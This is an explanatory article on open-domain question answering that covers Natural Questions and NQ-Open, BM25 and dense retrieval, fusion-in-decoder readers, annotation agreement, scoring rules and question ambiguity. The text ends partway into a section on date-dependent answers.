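# Natural Questions and open-domain question answering: how dense retrieval and fusion-in-decoder readers work and are scored

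## What open-domain question answering asks of a system

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question without being given a document that contains the answer. Given the question "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", for example, the system should return the string "Zone Improvement Plan". It may search a large body of text for evidence, usually all of English Wikipedia, or answer from what it learned in training. A standard test is NQ-Open, which takes its questions from Natural Questions, Google's 2019 data set of real search queries with answers marked in Wikipedia.

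*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) defines the open-domain task by its questions and answers alone, and leaves the source of evidence to whoever builds the system. Reading comprehension is easier because the system is also given a short text that contains the answer, and only has to locate the answer in it. In the best-known example, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), annotators wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph they were shown. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) treats reading comprehension as a simplified version of the open-domain task, because the relevant text has already been found. It compares an open-domain system with access to Wikipedia to a student in an open-book exam, who can look things up but isn't told which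 page to start from.

Questions are much harder to answer when the system must find the relevant passage itself. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built a system called DrQA and tested it on SQuAD questions with and without the passage. They scored it by exact match, the share of answers identical to one that the data set lists as correct, ignoring case, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". DrQA scored 69.5% when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given only the right article, and 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Poor search explains only part of the drop. For 77.8% of the questions, the answer string appeared somewhere in the five articles that DrQA retrieved, but DrQA answered only about a third of those questions correctly. Chen and colleagues attributed many of the errors to sentences that were on the right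 topic but contained the wrong answer.

Some of the drop also comes from SQuAD itself. Its annotators wrote their questions with a paragraph in front of them, and the questions can be hard to interpret without it. One asks which other auto club "chose to simplify the divide". Natural Questions takes its questions from people typing into a search engine, who do not have the answer in front of them, and this is a large part of its appeal.

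### One question through the pipeline

Most open-domain systems work in two stages. A retriever picks a few passages out of millions, and a reader produces an answer from the question and those passages. The stages are separate because a good reader compares every word of the question with every word of a passage, and doing that over all of Wikipedia for each question would take too much computation.

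Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, use the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to show why the first stage, retrieval, is difficult. Their system searches a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A useful passage would describe the actor Sala Baker as "best known for portraying the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy, in a sentence that contains neither "bad" nor "guy".

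The usual baseline for retrieval is BM25, a keyword-matching formula that dates from the 1990s. BM25 ignores word order and adds up a contribution from each word of the question. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) print in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, the score of a passage p for a question q is:

score(q, p) = sum over words t in q of log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × length of p / average length) + tf)

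Here N is the number of passages, df is the number of passages that contain the word t, and tf is how often t occurs in p. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. With logarithms to base 10, a word found in every passage adds nothing, while a word found in one passage out of a thousand has a weight of 3. The fraction after it makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before. At k = 0.9, the value that Karpukhin and colleagues used, one occurrence in a passage of average length adds 53% of the word's weight to the score, two add 69% and ten add 92%. The parameter b controls the correction for passage length, which makes little difference when every passage has 100 words.

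For the example question, the Sala Baker passage gets points for "lord" and "rings" but none for "bad" or "guy". Any other passage about the trilogy can get the same points, and one that also contains "bad guy" will tend to rank higher, whether or not it names the villain. Jurafsky and Martin call this the vocabulary mismatch problem, in which the person asking has to guess the words that the writer of the answer used.

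Dense retrieval gets around the mismatch by comparing vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, instead of words. A neural network called a text encoder turns each piece of text into a vector. The dense passage retriever (DPR) of Karpukhin and colleagues has one encoder for questions and another for passages, and each produces vectors of 768 numbers. DPR scores a passage against a question by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers at each position and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented vectors of three numbers, that the question is (2, 1, 0). A passage at (3, 1, 0) scores 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 and a passage at (0, 1, 4) scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so DPR ranks the first passage higher. Training adjusts the encoders until questions score highly with the passages that answer them. A passage about a "villain" can then score highly with a question about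 a "bad guy".

The arrangement also takes little computation per question. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes all 21 million in advance and encodes only the question when it arrives. Jurafsky and Martin note that a single network that read the question and passage together would estimate relevance more accurately, but it would have to process the entire collection again for every query.

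For 78.4% of NQ-Open test questions, at least one of the top 20 passages retrieved by DPR contains a correct answer string, compared with 59.1% for BM25. This measure, top-k retrieval accuracy (here with k = 20), is a little generous because it counts passages that contain the answer string without supporting the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, whose answer is "seven". A Wikipedia passage about Alabama's seven congressional districts supports that answer, but a passage that describes Alabama as one of seven states with a certain tax on food would also count.

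An extractive reader then copies its answer out of a passage. For each word in a passage, DPR's reader computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It scores a span by multiplying the start probability of the first word by the end probability of the last. It also scores each passage as a whole, and outputs the highest-scoring span from the highest-scoring passage. In the example, it would have to choose between the actor's name and the character's, which appear in the same sentence.

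A generative reader instead writes the answer word by word, and may use words that appear in none of the passages. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced the best-known reader of this type, fusion-in-decoder. It encodes up to 100 passages separately and draws on all of them as it writes. Extractive readers have more trouble combining passages because each candidate answer is a span of text in a single passage.

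A system can also answer questions without a retriever. Roberts and colleagues took T5, a Google language model that had learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, and trained it further on questions and answers alone. At test time it received only the question. They called this closed-book question answering, after exams that students take from memory. Accuracy on NQ-Open rose with size, from 25.7% for a version with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in which a network stores what it has learned) to 32.8% for one with around 11 billion. The larger version reached 35.2% after extra training in restoring names and dates deleted from Wikipedia sentences.

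*Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey by Srivastava and Memon (2024), lists rarer systems that have a retriever but no reader, because they search directly over candidate answer phrases. Most of the scores in the rest of this history come from pipelines with both parts.

### From TREC to learned retrieval

The task is much older than these systems. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering track to TREC, its annual Text Retrieval Conference. NIST's *Overview* of the track describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering not tied to one subject. According to NIST's *TREC-8 (1999) QA Data*, the test had 200 questions, but the organisers excluded two from the final scores after finding that the document collection didn't answer them. The most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions.

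That figure is higher than DrQA's eighteen years later, but the two measure different things. TREC accepted responses of up to 250 bytes, roughly a short paragraph. Simple word matching was adequate at that length, while 50-byte responses needed more sophisticated processing. NQ-Open's reference answers are even shorter, with at most five tokens (words or pieces of words).

TREC also faced a scoring problem that has still not been fully solved. In document retrieval, assessors can judge a document once and reuse that judgment for every later system, because the document has an identifier. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, point out that answers have no such identifier, so a new system may give a correct answer in a form that no assessor has judged. Exact match makes the test reusable by comparing each answer with a list of accepted strings, but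 it may mark some correct answers wrong.

Large systems of the following decade drew on many sources. IBM's DeepQA, which powered the Watson program that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined Wikipedia with databases, dictionaries and news articles, and relied on the same fact appearing in several places. DrQA, by Chen and colleagues, used only the text of about five million Wikipedia articles, where a fact might appear only once. A conventional search component selected articles by matching words and pairs of words, and a neural reader then looked for the answer in them. The search component was not trained, and if it missed the right article, the reader could not correct the error.

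Lee and colleagues removed that restriction in 2019 with ORQA, a system whose retriever and reader learned together from questions and answers. An untrained retriever searching 13 million blocks of text almost never finds anything useful to learn from, so they first trained it on a task that needs no questions. They took a sentence out of its surrounding text and trained the retriever to pick out the text it came from. ORQA scored 33.3% on NQ-Open, against 26.5% for the same reader with BM25. On SQuAD it scored 20.2%, against 33.2% with BM25, probably because SQuAD's annotators reused words from the paragraph they were looking at, which suits a keyword matcher. How much a learned retriever helps therefore depends on who wrote the questions and what they could see at the time.

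DPR followed in 2020. It skipped the extra pretraining step, trained its retriever on pairs of questions and passages, and reached 41.5%. That same year, Izacard and Grave combined DPR's retriever with their generative reader and reached 51.4%. The August 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook still teaches this retriever-and-reader design, now called retrieval-augmented generation, with a large language model as the reader. It also covers systems that choose when to search and which collection to use.

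### Where a correct answer can come from

Exact match gives a correct answer full marks however the system produced it. A system that answers the example question with "Sauron" may have found the Sala Baker passage and taken the name from it. It may instead have matched the question to a similar one in its training set, such as "who is the villain in lord of the rings", and repeated that answer. The encoder and reader also began as language models trained on huge amounts of text, where the name may have appeared often enough for the system to produce it without the passage.

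Scores from 2019 and 2020 show that the total reveals little about which of these happened. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) includes in its comparison a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer word for word, without consulting Wikipedia.

| System | Text searched at test time | How it answers | Exact match on NQ-Open | Reported by |
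|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with a neural reader | Wikipedia | copies a span | 26.5% | Lee and colleagues |
| Nearest training question | training questions only | repeats the stored answer | 26.7% | Lewis and colleagues |
| T5, about 11 billion parameters | none | writes the answer | 35.2% | Roberts and colleagues |
| DPR | Wikipedia | copies a span | 41.5% | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| Fusion-in-decoder, large | Wikipedia | writes the answer | 51.4% | Izacard and Grave |

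The program that looks up an old question scores as well as a system that searches Wikipedia by keyword and reads the results. T5, the closed-book model, beats both without consulting any text. The two systems at the bottom of the table beat the lookup program and T5, so they clearly gain something from retrieval. But the gap between two totals doesn't measure how often a system used its evidence, because a pipeline can answer some questions by reading and others from memory. Even an extractive reader, which can only output words from the passages it is given, may choose a span because it learned the answer in training, or may copy "seven" from the passage about food tax.

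Whether a system takes its answers from retrieved passages or from its weights matters when facts change. The T5 model of Roberts and colleagues answered "James Brokenshire" when asked for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, but the data set listed his successor, Karen Bradley. A system that takes its answers from passages can use updated facts if it is given a newer copy of Wikipedia. A model that relies on its weights needs retraining, and Roberts and colleagues warn that their training method does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. Retrieved text also lets the user check the answer, but only if the answer came from that text.

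A single score does not show which route a system took to its answers. Lewis and colleagues grouped test questions by whether the same question, or at least the same answer, had appeared in training, and scored each group separately. This exposes answers learned from the training set, but a new question may still concern a fact that the model learned in pretraining. To catch those cases, an experimenter has to change the passages, for instance by replacing "Sauron" with another name, and see whether the answer changes too.

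## How Natural Questions was collected and annotated

The questions and reference answers in NQ-Open come from Natural Questions, a dataset Google released in January 2019 for a different task. In that task, a system received a question and one whole Wikipedia page, and had to find the answer on the page or report that the page didn't contain it. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) collected 307,373 questions for training, 7,830 for development (tuning and comparing systems) and 7,842 for a test set that they kept private.

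### Why Google used real queries

Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019), who announced the data set on Google's research blog, wrote that no large public collection of real questions and answers existed because it is hard to get many questions from people who want to know the answer, and someone still has to find the answers. They qualified this claim in a footnote after a reader pointed out DuReader, a Chinese collection of Baidu searches. Two English collections already used real Bing queries. WikiQA had only 3,047 questions. MS MARCO had 100,000, but its annotators wrote the answers in their own words, which makes automatic scoring harder.

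The easier way to get questions is to show people a text and ask them to write some. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to spend about four minutes on a Wikipedia paragraph and write up to five questions about it. The researchers told workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting on the web page.

SQuAD's questions still resembled the text around their answers. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a multilingual data set and shares three authors with the Natural Questions paper, measured this resemblance. It counted the words that each question shared with the 200 characters around its answer, leaving out the 100 most frequent words. English questions in XQuAD, which come from SQuAD, shared 1.52 words on average, compared with 0.38 for English questions in TyDi QA, whose writers had not seen the answers. *Frustratingly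 Easy Natural Question Answering* (2019) calls SQuAD's problem "observational bias". The word overlap probably explains BM25's advantage on SQuAD.

People who don't know the answer also ask vaguer questions. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", where the person might want a chemical formula or the name of a plant. Someone reading a paragraph about sugar cane would know which to ask for. Vague questions are realistic, but they make it harder to decide which answers are correct.

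Kwiatkowski and colleagues also wanted systems to judge whether a text answers a question. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, tested this with questions that crowdworkers had deliberately made unanswerable, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued that a system could spot such questions with little reasoning. Asai and Choi (2020) found some support for this in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*. A leading model given the text could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 94.1% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 82.5% for a leading model for Natural Questions.

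But real queries also contain clues to whether they can be answered. Asai and Choi also trained a classifier on the questions alone. It was right for 72.7% of Natural Questions, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the more common category. Some queries, such as "which of the following would result in an snp?", are easy to recognise as unanswerable because they refer to something only the user could see.

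### Which queries passed the filters

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started from Google queries of eight words or more that several users had typed within a short period. They preferred longer queries because these tend to be more complex. They then kept queries that matched at least one of five patterns:

- The query starts with "who", "when" or "where", followed directly by a form of "do" or a modal verb such as "can", or by a form of "be" or "have" with another verb later on. An example is "where does the nature conservancy get its funding".
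- It starts with "who", followed directly by a verb other than "be", as in "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s".
- It names more than one entity and also contains an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner (a word such as "the"). "How far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio" fits this description.
- It contains a noun phrase that names a category, such as "comedian", directly after a preposition or a relative clause.
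- It ends with a noun phrase of that kind and contains no preposition or relative clause.

These patterns were meant to discard most queries that weren't questions, but they let through "american comedian on have i got news for you". The team checked by hand and found that the filters accepted most questions, except those beginning with "how to".

As a last filter, the team ran each query through Google's search engine and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. Annotators then read the highest-ranked Wikipedia page.

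The questions are real but not a typical sample of what people search for. They exclude short queries, how-to questions, and questions for which Google ranked other websites well above Wikipedia. Two of the five patterns require an opening word that asks for a person, a time or a place, which favours answers that are names and dates. Several people also had to type the same query within a short period, which probably favours questions about whatever was popular at the time, such as "when does season 15 of ncis come out". Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledged that relying on Wikipedia might introduce biases, and suggested that later collections could add other sources, shorter queries and how-to questions.

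### Three decisions by one annotator

About 50 annotators worked on the data and spent an average of 80 seconds on each question. Each annotator made three decisions in a row about a question.

The annotator first judged whether the question was good or bad, without seeing the Wikipedia page. A good question asks for a fact and can be answered with an entity or an explanation. A bad question is ambiguous or incomprehensible, is clearly based on a false assumption, asks for an opinion, or doesn't ask for facts at all.

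If the question was good, the annotator opened the page and looked for a long answer, which is the first paragraph, table, list or list item with enough information to work out the complete answer. If the information was spread over several paragraphs, the annotator had to mark the question as having no answer. Paragraphs make up 73% of the long answers and whole tables 19%.

Finally, the annotator looked inside the long answer for a short answer, which could be either one or more entities or a "yes" or "no". For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about the actor's looks and talent, and the short answer is "jet-black". For "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", the short answer is "no". For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", the long answer explains that the R stands for "Regina", but the annotator marked no short answer.

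| Outcome of the three decisions | Share of training questions |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, but no answer on the page | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and a short answer | 35% |
| Long answer and "yes" or "no" | 1% |

49% of the questions have a long answer, and 36% have a short or yes/no answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% without a long answer in the data because they saw deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task.

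"No answer" means only that an annotator found none on one page. Asai and Choi searched the web for answers to 450 development questions that all the annotators had marked as having no answer. They classed 38% as too ill-defined to answer, such as "where is turkey commodity largely produced in our country", and another 3% as having a false premise. But 25% were ordinary factual questions that Google had paired with an unhelpful page. When Asai and Choi found answers to these factual questions, about three quarters were on websites other than Wikipedia and 22% were on a different Wikipedia page. Of the 450 questions, another 20% needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph gave, and 6% required the reader to combine several facts.

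In the remaining 8%, the answer was on the page but every annotator missed it. One of these questions was who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, and the answer, Vivica A. Fox, is on the film's Wikipedia page. Annotators can easily miss an answer in 80 seconds, because the pages have 131 paragraphs on average.

### How far annotators agree

Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked the quality of the annotations in two ways. First, they drew 139 items at random from those with a long answer, and four experts judged each answer as correct beyond reasonable doubt, correct but debatable, or wrong. The experts worked separately, then met to settle their disagreements. They later repeated the process for short answers.

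| Expert judgment | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

An answer was "debatable" if one reasonable person could be satisfied with it and another could raise a reasonable doubt. The question "who was the first person to see earth from space" led to a paragraph about Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space. The experts called this debatable because the paragraph does not establish that his spacecraft had a window.

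Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted debatable answers as correct, which gave a precision (the share of given answers that are acceptable) of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. These figures are fairly rough, since a sample of 139 leaves a margin of error of about five points either way on the 90%. The experts were the paper's first four authors and had written the annotation guidelines, so the check was not independent. It also covered only questions with an answer, so it could not detect answers that annotators had overlooked.

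For the second check, the team collected 24 more annotations for each item, making 25 in total. The share of annotators who found an answer predicted its quality well. When more than 80% gave a long answer, the experts nearly always judged the answer correct, and when fewer than 20% did, it was usually wrong. Most of the disagreement between those levels came from debatable answers. For example, 23 of the 25 annotators found a long answer to "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo", which the experts judged correct. Only 13 found one for "when are hops added to the brewing process", which the experts judged debatable.

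Annotators who agreed that a page had an answer could still choose different words. The most extreme case was the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", which received 11 distinct but correct short answers. Six annotators marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six chose longer, more precise phrases about the pulmonary valve and arteries. The last five decided there was no adequate short answer.

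On average, the most common long answer to a question in Natural Questions accounted for 83% of its long-answer annotations. The most common short answer accounted for 64% of the short-answer annotations, and the three most common short answers together accounted for 90%. A single annotator's short answer is therefore often not the only acceptable one. Training questions have just one annotation each, while development and test questions have five, each from a different person.

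### The official score

The official score accounts for annotators disagreeing about whether a question has an answer and what that answer is. If at least two of the five annotators gave an answer, the system must give one that matches at least one of theirs. Otherwise, it must return no answer. This rule applies separately to long and short answers.

The 25-way annotations gave some support for a threshold of two out of five annotators. When at least 40% of the annotators gave a long answer, the experts accepted the answer in 114 of 122 cases.

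For short answers, a system must select exactly the same text as one of the annotators, according to the documentation of PrimeQA, a question-answering toolkit that includes the scoring function. Suppose five annotators respond to the question about the right ventricle with "to the lungs", "to the lungs", "lungs", a longer phrase about the pulmonary arteries, and no answer. Four of the five answered, so a system that returns nothing is wrong. A system that selects "to the lungs" or "lungs" in the same place is right, but one that selects "the lungs" is wrong, even though four of the 25 annotators in the study chose that phrase. If four of the five annotators had given no answer, all of these phrases would be wrong.

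Kwiatkowski and colleagues then separate two kinds of error, answering wrongly and failing to answer:

precision = correct answers given / all answers given

recall = correct answers given / questions that at least two annotators answered

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system is tested on ten questions, six of which have an answer under the two-annotator rule. It answers five and gets four right, so its precision is 4/5 (80%), its recall is 4/6 (67%), and its F1 is 73%. Leaving an unanswerable question blank doesn't directly raise the score, but answering it would lower precision. A system that never answered would have zero recall, even though leaving the question blank would be correct for about half of the questions.

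### Why a model can beat one annotator

To find out how well people do on this measure, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took questions with 25 annotations each and set aside five annotations per question as the reference. Against these, they scored one person's responses and those of a "super-annotator" built from the other 20 annotations. The super-annotator gave no answer if fewer than eight of the 20 people had given one, and otherwise gave the most common answer. The single annotator reached an F1 of 57.5% on short answers and 73.4% on long answers, while the super-annotator reached 75.7% and 87.2%.

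The super-annotator does better because it can predict what five other people will say. Suppose that 60% of annotators would give the same answer to a certain question, and the other 40% would give none. The chance that at least two of five random annotators answer is:

1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.913

A system that always gives the common answer to such questions will be right 91% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator gives that answer 60% of the time and is then right with probability 0.913. The other 40% of the time, the annotator gives no answer and is right with probability 0.087. The annotator's overall chance of being right is therefore 0.6 × 0.913 + 0.4 × 0.087, or about 58%. An annotator may have a good reason for giving no answer, but usually loses the point because most other annotators would have answered.

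A model can learn to do what the super-annotator does. Each training question has only one annotation, but across 307,373 questions the model can learn how often people accept a certain type of answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues work out the best policy for the simple case where everyone who answers gives the same answer. To be right as often as possible, a model should answer whenever it predicts that at least 31% of annotators would, even if the rest would find nothing.

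Clark and colleagues compare this to a game with preferred answers, which a large pool of people or a well-trained model can learn to play better than any one person. A model that outscores the single annotator has not necessarily understood the page better. Human scores on other data sets may also be calculated differently. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, calculates its human score by majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question, and notes that the single-person score for the original SQuAD was probably too low.

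Models soon outscored the single annotator. The best system in the original paper had an F1 of 35.7% on short answers in the development set. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) reports 52.7% with BERT, a Google language model pretrained on large amounts of text. *RikiNet* (2020) reports the first single model to beat the single annotator on both tasks, with 74.3% on long answers and 57.9% on short answers in the test set. Its 0.4-point lead on short answers is too small to mean much, because the human figure comes from at most 302 questions.

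| System or person | Long answers, F1 | Short answers, precision | Short answers, recall | Short answers, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Alberti and colleagues) | 64.7% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Single annotator | 73.4% | 63.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| *RikiNet* | 75.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% | 59.3% |
| Super-annotator | 87.2% | 79.1% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

The models in the table were scored on the full development set, while the two human rows are based on the smaller sample with 25 annotations per question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the super-annotator's score as an effective upper limit for models, and in early 2021 the best models were still well below it.

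Much of that gap came from deciding whether to answer. Asai and Choi tested ETC, a model for long documents that was close to the best at the time. When they gave the model labels showing whether each question had a long answer, a short answer or neither, its F1 on long answers rose from 75.8% to 84.6%, which is 2.6 points below the super-annotator. On short answers it rose from 57.4% to 62.5%, and to 68.3% when they also gave it the right paragraph. Annotators find the same decision difficult, since any two of them agreed on whether a question was answerable only 78.9% of the time. NQ-Open removes the decision by keeping only questions that have a short answer.

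## How the data set became NQ-Open, and what was lost

Natural Questions supplies a Wikipedia page with every question, so it could not test open-domain systems as it stood. Lee and colleagues converted it in 2019 to train and test ORQA, their system with a learned retriever. They discarded the pages and kept only questions with a short answer. They also removed answers of more than five tokens, because longer ones tend to look like snippets instead of standard names or dates.

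Google keeps the original test set private, so Lee and colleagues tested on the original development set and held out a random tenth of the training questions for development.

| NQ-Open set | Source in Natural Questions | Questions | Annotators per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | training set | 79,168 | 1 |
| Development | training set | 8,757 | 1 |
| Test | development set | 3,610 | 5 |

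The training and development sets together keep 29% of the original training questions, while the test set keeps 46% of the original development questions. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) explain in *AmbigQA* how the number of annotators affects which questions survive. A question entered NQ-Open if at least one annotator had given a short answer. If each annotator has a 50% chance of giving one, the question has a 50% chance of surviving with one annotator but a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) with five. The test set therefore contains more questions that people struggled to answer. For 33.9% of test questions, most annotators gave no short answer.

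The official Natural Questions scoring treats a question as unanswerable if only one of the five annotators answered it. NQ-Open keeps the question and accepts only that annotator's answer. NQ-Open always marks a blank answer wrong, so it does not measure whether a system can detect when its evidence is too weak.

Having five annotators also makes the scoring more lenient. Test questions have 1.8 different reference answers on average, compared with 1.2 for development questions, and a system only has to match one of them. When Min and colleagues accepted only the first reference answer, DPR's score fell from 41.5% to 29.8% on the test set and from 39.8% to 37.0% on the development set. The normal scores on the two sets are similar because the test set's additional accepted answers offset its harder questions.

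The test questions come from the original development set, which Google released with its annotations, so the answers are public. Researchers can score a system without submitting it to Google. But they can also tune it on the test questions, and the answers may end up in the text that language models are trained on.

### A Wikipedia without tables

Lee and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018 because the 2016 copy that DrQA had searched was no longer publicly available. They split it into just over 13 million blocks. Most later systems use the version by Karpukhin and colleagues, which has 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Karpukhin's group extracted the running text of each article with DrQA's program, which removes tables, lists, disambiguation pages and infoboxes (the fact boxes beside many articles). They then put the article's title in front of each passage.

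Whole tables made up 19% of the long answers in Natural Questions, so the corpus lacks the text that annotators relied on for many questions. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR, they looked in the new corpus for the passage the annotator had marked for each training question, and found it for only 58,880 of the 79,168. The other 26% had no match because the Wikipedia versions differed or the text had been processed differently. Many of these questions may still have an answer in the corpus, since the same fact can appear in another passage.

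The corpus and the reference answers also come from different dates. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how language models use long inputs, gives the example "what nfl team does robert griffin iii play for". The reference answer is "currently a free agent", but the 2018 corpus has him playing for the Baltimore Ravens, so a system that reads the corpus correctly is marked wrong. To reduce such mismatches, *The Power of Noise* (2024), a study of retrieval for language models, added the original Natural Questions pages to the 2018 corpus.

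### Questions with more than one correct answer

Many questions are also ambiguous without the page. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" could refer to either of two American football players, Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III. An annotator given the page about one of them has only one number to find, but an NQ-Open system has to guess which player the annotator read about.

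To find out how common this is, Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open and paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each. When the workers found several answers, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as few words as possible. Two workers did this separately for every development and test question, and a third checked and combined their answers unless they matched exactly. In the end, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer.

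Min and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 development items by the source of the ambiguity. Some items had more than one source.

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | What season do Meredith and Derek get married in *Grey's Anatomy*? | 5 (informally), 7 (legally) |
| Which property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
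| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have? | 69.5 (Jr.), 91.5 (III) |
| Which type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
| Which date | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | a different date for each season |
| Two questions in one | 3% | Who was British PM and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill, Victor Hope |

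The claim that over half of the questions are ambiguous is probably too strong. One NQ-Open question asks who did the artwork for Pink Floyd's *The Wall*. Besides the illustrator Gerald Scarfe, the AmbigQA data lists the cinematographer of the film version, which answers a different question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes this as a recurring fault, where the extra answers are correct only if the question is changed. It also reports factual errors and missing interpretations, so the annotations sometimes understate ambiguity as well as overstate it.

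*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if its correct answers cannot all be true under one interpretation. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" is labelled ambiguous in AmbigQA because its answers include a peak, a state and a country. These all describe the same place, so the question is unambiguous under the stricter definition. Of 1,679 AmbigQA questions, Lee, Park and colleagues labelled 414 (25%) as ambiguous. Another 206 that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are unambiguous under the stricter definition. The 25% share is well below the one Min and colleagues found, but still substantial.

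Systems in 2020 were poor at finding all the answers. Min and colleagues retrieved passages with DPR and had BART, a language model from Facebook, use them to generate a list of answers. They scored each list by its F1 against the reference answers. Their best version, which combined several models, reached 35.9% on the test set and 26.0% on the questions with several answers. It usually listed too few answers, with a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 25.3% on development questions that had several.

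It is often impossible to tell from a question alone whether it is ambiguous. A classifier given only the question predicted this with 67% accuracy, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

Min and colleagues suspect that ambiguity makes systems look worse than they are on NQ-Open. In a sample of 50 predictions, the best version of their system correctly answered 13 of the 20 questions that had only one answer, or 65%, while the best scores on NQ-Open at the time were around 42%. Twenty questions are too few to measure the effect. Ambiguity may matter less for comparisons than for the scores themselves, since *Lost in the Middle* reached similar conclusions when it repeated its experiments on unambiguous questions alone.

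### Long answers to ambiguous questions

A list of answers can leave a reader puzzled about why they differ. Someone given two names for the ruler of France in 1830 may not know that a revolution replaced one with the other. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) collected paragraphs that explain such differences. They started from 6,790 AmbigQA questions with two to six interpretations and dropped 474 because their annotators doubted the interpretations. Answers to the remaining 6,316 questions average 65 words, compared with 2.2 words in NQ-Open.

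Stelmakh and colleagues score a paragraph in two ways. For the first score, Disambig-F1, a reading-comprehension model tries to answer each rewritten question from the paragraph, and the score is the average word overlap between its answers and the reference answers. ROUGE-L measures how closely the paragraph's wording follows the ones people wrote. The overall score is their geometric mean, which is low if either one is low:

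DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

The best system tested was T5 with five retrieved passages. It had a Disambig-F1 of 26.4 and a ROUGE-L of 43.0, so its DR score was √(26.4 × 43.0), or 33.7. Without any passages, T5 scored 15.7. People who had to find the interpretations themselves scored 42.3, and people who were given the AmbigQA answers scored 61.8.

T5 scored only 2.8 points below the people working without the AmbigQA answers on ROUGE-L, but 12.6 points below them on Disambig-F1. It could write a suitable paragraph, but often left out or confused the facts. When asked who won the mayor's race in St. Petersburg, Florida, it wrote that Rick Baker won in 2017 and then that Rick Kriseman defeated him that year.

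A system can also ask the user what they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides clarification questions for 5,653 ambiguous questions from this line of work. NQ-Open accepts only answers that match one of its listed strings, so neither a paragraph nor a clarification question would score.

### Questions that depend on date or place

Some questions have one correct answer at a time, but that answer changes. The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on when or where the question is asked. They counted a question as dependent only if at least two of its three annotators agreed.

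Answers found in tables are more likely to change over time than answers found only in paragraphs. Among the training questions that Zhang and Choi checked, annotators judged that the answer depended on the date for 41.6% of those with an answer in a table, compared with 11.1% of those with answers only in paragraphs. Tables often hold records, rankings and current office-holders. The standard corpus leaves out tables, so it lacks the sources of many of the answers most likely to be out of date.

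To test whether a newer corpus would fix the problem, Zhang and Choi gave one to DPR, which had been trained on NQ-Open, and scored it against answers that were correct in February 2021. They separated questions whose answers had changed since 2018 from those whose answers had not.

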